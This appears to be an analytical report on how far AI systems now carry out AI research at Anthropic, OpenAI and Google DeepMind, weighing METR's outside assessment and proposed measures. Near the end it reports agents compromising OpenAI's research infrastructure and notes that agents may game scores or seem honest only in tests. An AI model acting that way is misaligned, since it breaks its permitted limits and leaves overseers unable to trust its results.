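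A grading error that stayed the same every month would distort the level more than the trend. But if the version of Claude that graded the tasks, or its instructions, changed between February and August, some of the increase could come from that change.

People could check much of this by grading a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers, then publishing how often they agreed with Claude. They would need to include tasks close to the boundary between collaborating and leading, since the 26 percent depends on where that boundary falls. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measures such as this one. Until they report, the index is good evidence that AI's role has grown a lot, but weaker evidence that AI leads a quarter of the work.

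### Tests of execution and judgment

Anthropic has also tested separately how well Claude carries out research work and how well it decides what to do next. Claude's results for execution are very strong. It succeeded, as judged by Claude, on 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks, which include problems whose answer the engineer can't foresee. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimated this would normally have taken two to three days.

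Claude has made the same progress on a test that doesn't depend on its opinion. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic had already chosen the goal, and Claude could test each idea by timing the code.

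To test judgment, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open questions, such as why a model scored badly on a test. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course. It showed several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

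Anthropic noted that this comparison isn't fair, because it chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how Claude would do across all such decisions. If researchers go astray at one decision in ten, Claude's step would be better about 24 percent of the time (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). Claude's step would be better half the time only if researchers went astray at about two thirds of decisions. Researchers surely go astray less often than that, so in early 2026 they were still well ahead of Claude at choosing the next step.

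The judge's hindsight probably exaggerated both results. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step, which had failed in one set of sessions and worked in the other, but nobody tried Claude's suggestions. A sensible step can fail through bad luck, which makes an untested alternative look better than it is. When the researcher's step worked, an equally good alternative could look worse because it hadn't been shown to work. A better test would be to carry out both steps and compare the results, though this would take far more resources.

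A model with worse judgment than a researcher can still give a useful second opinion. If Claude spots some of the researcher's mistakes and the researcher can recognise a good objection, the pair will do better than either alone. This is also closer to how people at Anthropic use Claude.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a project in which Claude made many more of the decisions. The project studied an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The floor was the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Researchers measured how much of the gap between the two a method closed. If the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80, a method that scores 70 has closed half the gap.

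Two people working for about a week closed 23 percent of the gap, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent. On the 60-to-80 scale, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 per agent-hour.

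This is the best single example of AI doing research by itself, but the agents worked for about 800 hours, ten times what two people would have put in over a 40-hour week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try one idea after another and see at once which raised the score. The agents clearly solved the problem they were given, but only part of the underlying one, because their method didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic puts into use.

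### How much judgment matters

Anthropic argued in its June report that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good judgment. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at this. If people focus on choosing what to pursue and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more work.

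That is true, but making ideas easier to carry out also makes judgment more valuable when computing power is limited. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month, and 5 percent of its ideas work. A researcher whose choices work 10 percent of the time would double the number of successes, as useful as doubling the computing power. An AI that proposes another thousand ideas of average quality would add nothing until somebody worked out which ones to test. Zuckerberg had described the same problem in Meta's work on its advertising system.

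### OpenAI's account

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published a similar account of its own work, *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

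Until June, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than their coding agents did. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieve, since an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a workday.

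OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure, and they have since taken on a lot of technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Agents may influence plans more than that fraction suggests, because a plan can be a paragraph long and the code for it thousands of lines. But OpenAI said separately that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

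Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but they still needed a lot of steering. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge sessions whose outcome it could establish, and grouped them by how long the task would have taken a person. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with how an intern works, doing useful work for days as long as somebody is available to correct mistakes.

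Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence is less formal. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Researchers had no reason to change this behaviour to make the product look good, so the declines are good evidence that agents were solving their infrastructure problems.

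Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot too. It thought agents were speeding up research meaningfully but didn't estimate by how much.

### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, drew a more cautious conclusion from similar figures. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model abilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment.

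About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that, as of September, AI completed 91.3 percent of the laboratory's code changes, but only 11.9 percent counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. If both percentages cover the same changes, AI wrote about 79 percent of them under repeated direction from a person.

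The three-round limit is a fairly crude test. A change would count as autonomous even if an engineer settled every difficult question in one long instruction, but not if the engineer just said "looks good, carry on" three times. The limit is also much looser than Anthropic's top grade, which explains how DeepMind can report 11.9 percent of changes as fully autonomous while Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work.

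| Laboratory | Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI led | 26% | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour tasks with at least one human intervention | More than half | First seven months of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes with fewer than three rounds of human instructions | 11.9% | September 2026 |

In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's summary of an interview with him (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term usually means an AI building its own successor, but he used it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model.

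His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. Huxiu argues that each improvement in AI takes many more experiments and much more computing power than the last. If so, AI could be contributing a lot even if progress is only steady, because progress might have slowed without it. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than his colleagues were in writing, as Anthropic's leaders had been about how much of their company's code AI wrote. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend.

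### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw results for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

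METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the access mattered because, until then, the public had learned about such things mainly from the AI companies themselves.

METR relied mainly on the AECI, a combined test score that Anthropic adapted from an index by Epoch AI. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

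Including unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier calculation without the newest ones had given about 1.7. The internal results also make it much harder to argue, as someone looking only at public models could, that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. After weighing all the evidence, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

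That conclusion covers tasks with clear goals and answers that can be checked, which are also the tasks Claude does best as a researcher. METR was unsure how far the result extended to messier work. Anthropic's tests are becoming too easy for its best models, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

METR then guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought other causes had probably played a part in late 2025. Its researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. They also found that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told them of "signs of life"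 that suggested this might change soon.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

METR's figures put Anthropic close to its own threshold, which is AI doubling the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone sped it up by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), close to the 1.77 that Kwa's uplift model gave for the second quarter. With AI still causing 80 percent of the increase, progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to have doubled it, which is well inside METR's range.

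Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as concluding from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code for roughly the last eight months of the earlier period, so comparing the company with one that had no AI at all would give a larger factor, which supports her conclusion. But METR itself raised the possibility that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would weaken it. Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold or very nearly reached it, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

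Anthropic had sounded more definite in public than in private. In the public version of its August risk report, it called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and it was right, because most people would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the speed-up was still some way below two.

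In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had criticized the February report more strongly.

### The redactions

Readers can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

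That is a respectable reason, especially for a company whose chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. METR could at least describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgment.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The redacted material therefore may not settle the question.

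METR disclosed two other possible sources of bias. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in the future. Any evaluator that depends on a company's invitation will have this problem, and a legal right of access would be the obvious remedy.

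### Better measures

Almost all the evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers this evidence insufficient to measure or forecast automated research. It calls for collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. It also warns that even with good indicators, it may not be possible to detect or rule out a runaway acceleration in advance.

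In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as one measure of model capability, and Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the same data for Anthropic. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Pachocki suggested that laboratories could agree on limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

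Loss is precise, and companies already record it. But it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a company could stay within an agreed limit on loss while its models became much better at research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but thought a limit should be based on other measures as well.

The three laboratories already collect most of the data needed to measure how much research AI does by itself. OpenAI counts human interventions and groups tasks by length, DeepMind counts rounds of instructions, and Anthropic grades whether the person or the AI leads. If all three reported how many times a person had to intervene in tasks of a given length, outsiders could compare the laboratories and see whether the number was falling. Outsiders would also need to know how many of the results still stood a few months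 later. OpenAI acknowledges that measures of success like these could be more useful than the amount of code, but says they are hard to develop and validate.

### Speeding up alignment research

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. If AI speeds up alignment work as much as everything else, faster progress might be no more dangerous than slow progress. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt this, because it is unclear whether alignment would keep up with gains in other abilities. OpenAI itself says it "cannot assume" that alignment will keep up.

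The experiment in which Claude's agents closed 97 percent of the gap is encouraging because it concerned an alignment problem and cost only $18,000 in computing power. A shortage of chips limits testing ideas on small models less than it limits training a new frontier model, so AI could speed up that testing more.

But success on that problem could be scored. Researchers can quickly tell whether a change makes training faster, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest in tests. An agent that tries thousands of ideas may also find one that raises the score without solving the problem. When people tried the agents' method on Anthropic's production models, they found that it didn't transfer cleanly. Alignment research therefore depends heavily on knowing which results to trust, and people are still much better at that than AI.

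Suppose AI makes carrying out experiments ten times as fast but doesn't reduce the time spent on judgment. If execution takes up 80 percent of the time in a project to improve a model's abilities, the project becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If it takes up 50 percent of an alignment project, that project becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Alignment research would speed up but still fall behind work on models' abilities. Nobody has measured these proportions, and they surely vary a lot between projects.

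Researchers also need to be able to trust the agents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. An agent that breaks the rules while optimising code is a security problem, and an agent that breaks them while testing whether the next model is safe could also mislead the people relying on the result.

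How fast alignment research progresses also depends on how much computing power and staff time companies give it, and time saved elsewhere doesn't automatically go to safety. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power Astra used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent within a week, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

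Chan and colleagues want companies to measure whether automation is speeding up capabilities more than safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the research is keeping up. Anthropic's September measurements include how it allocates its computing power. METR had also planned to check how the company divided that power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.
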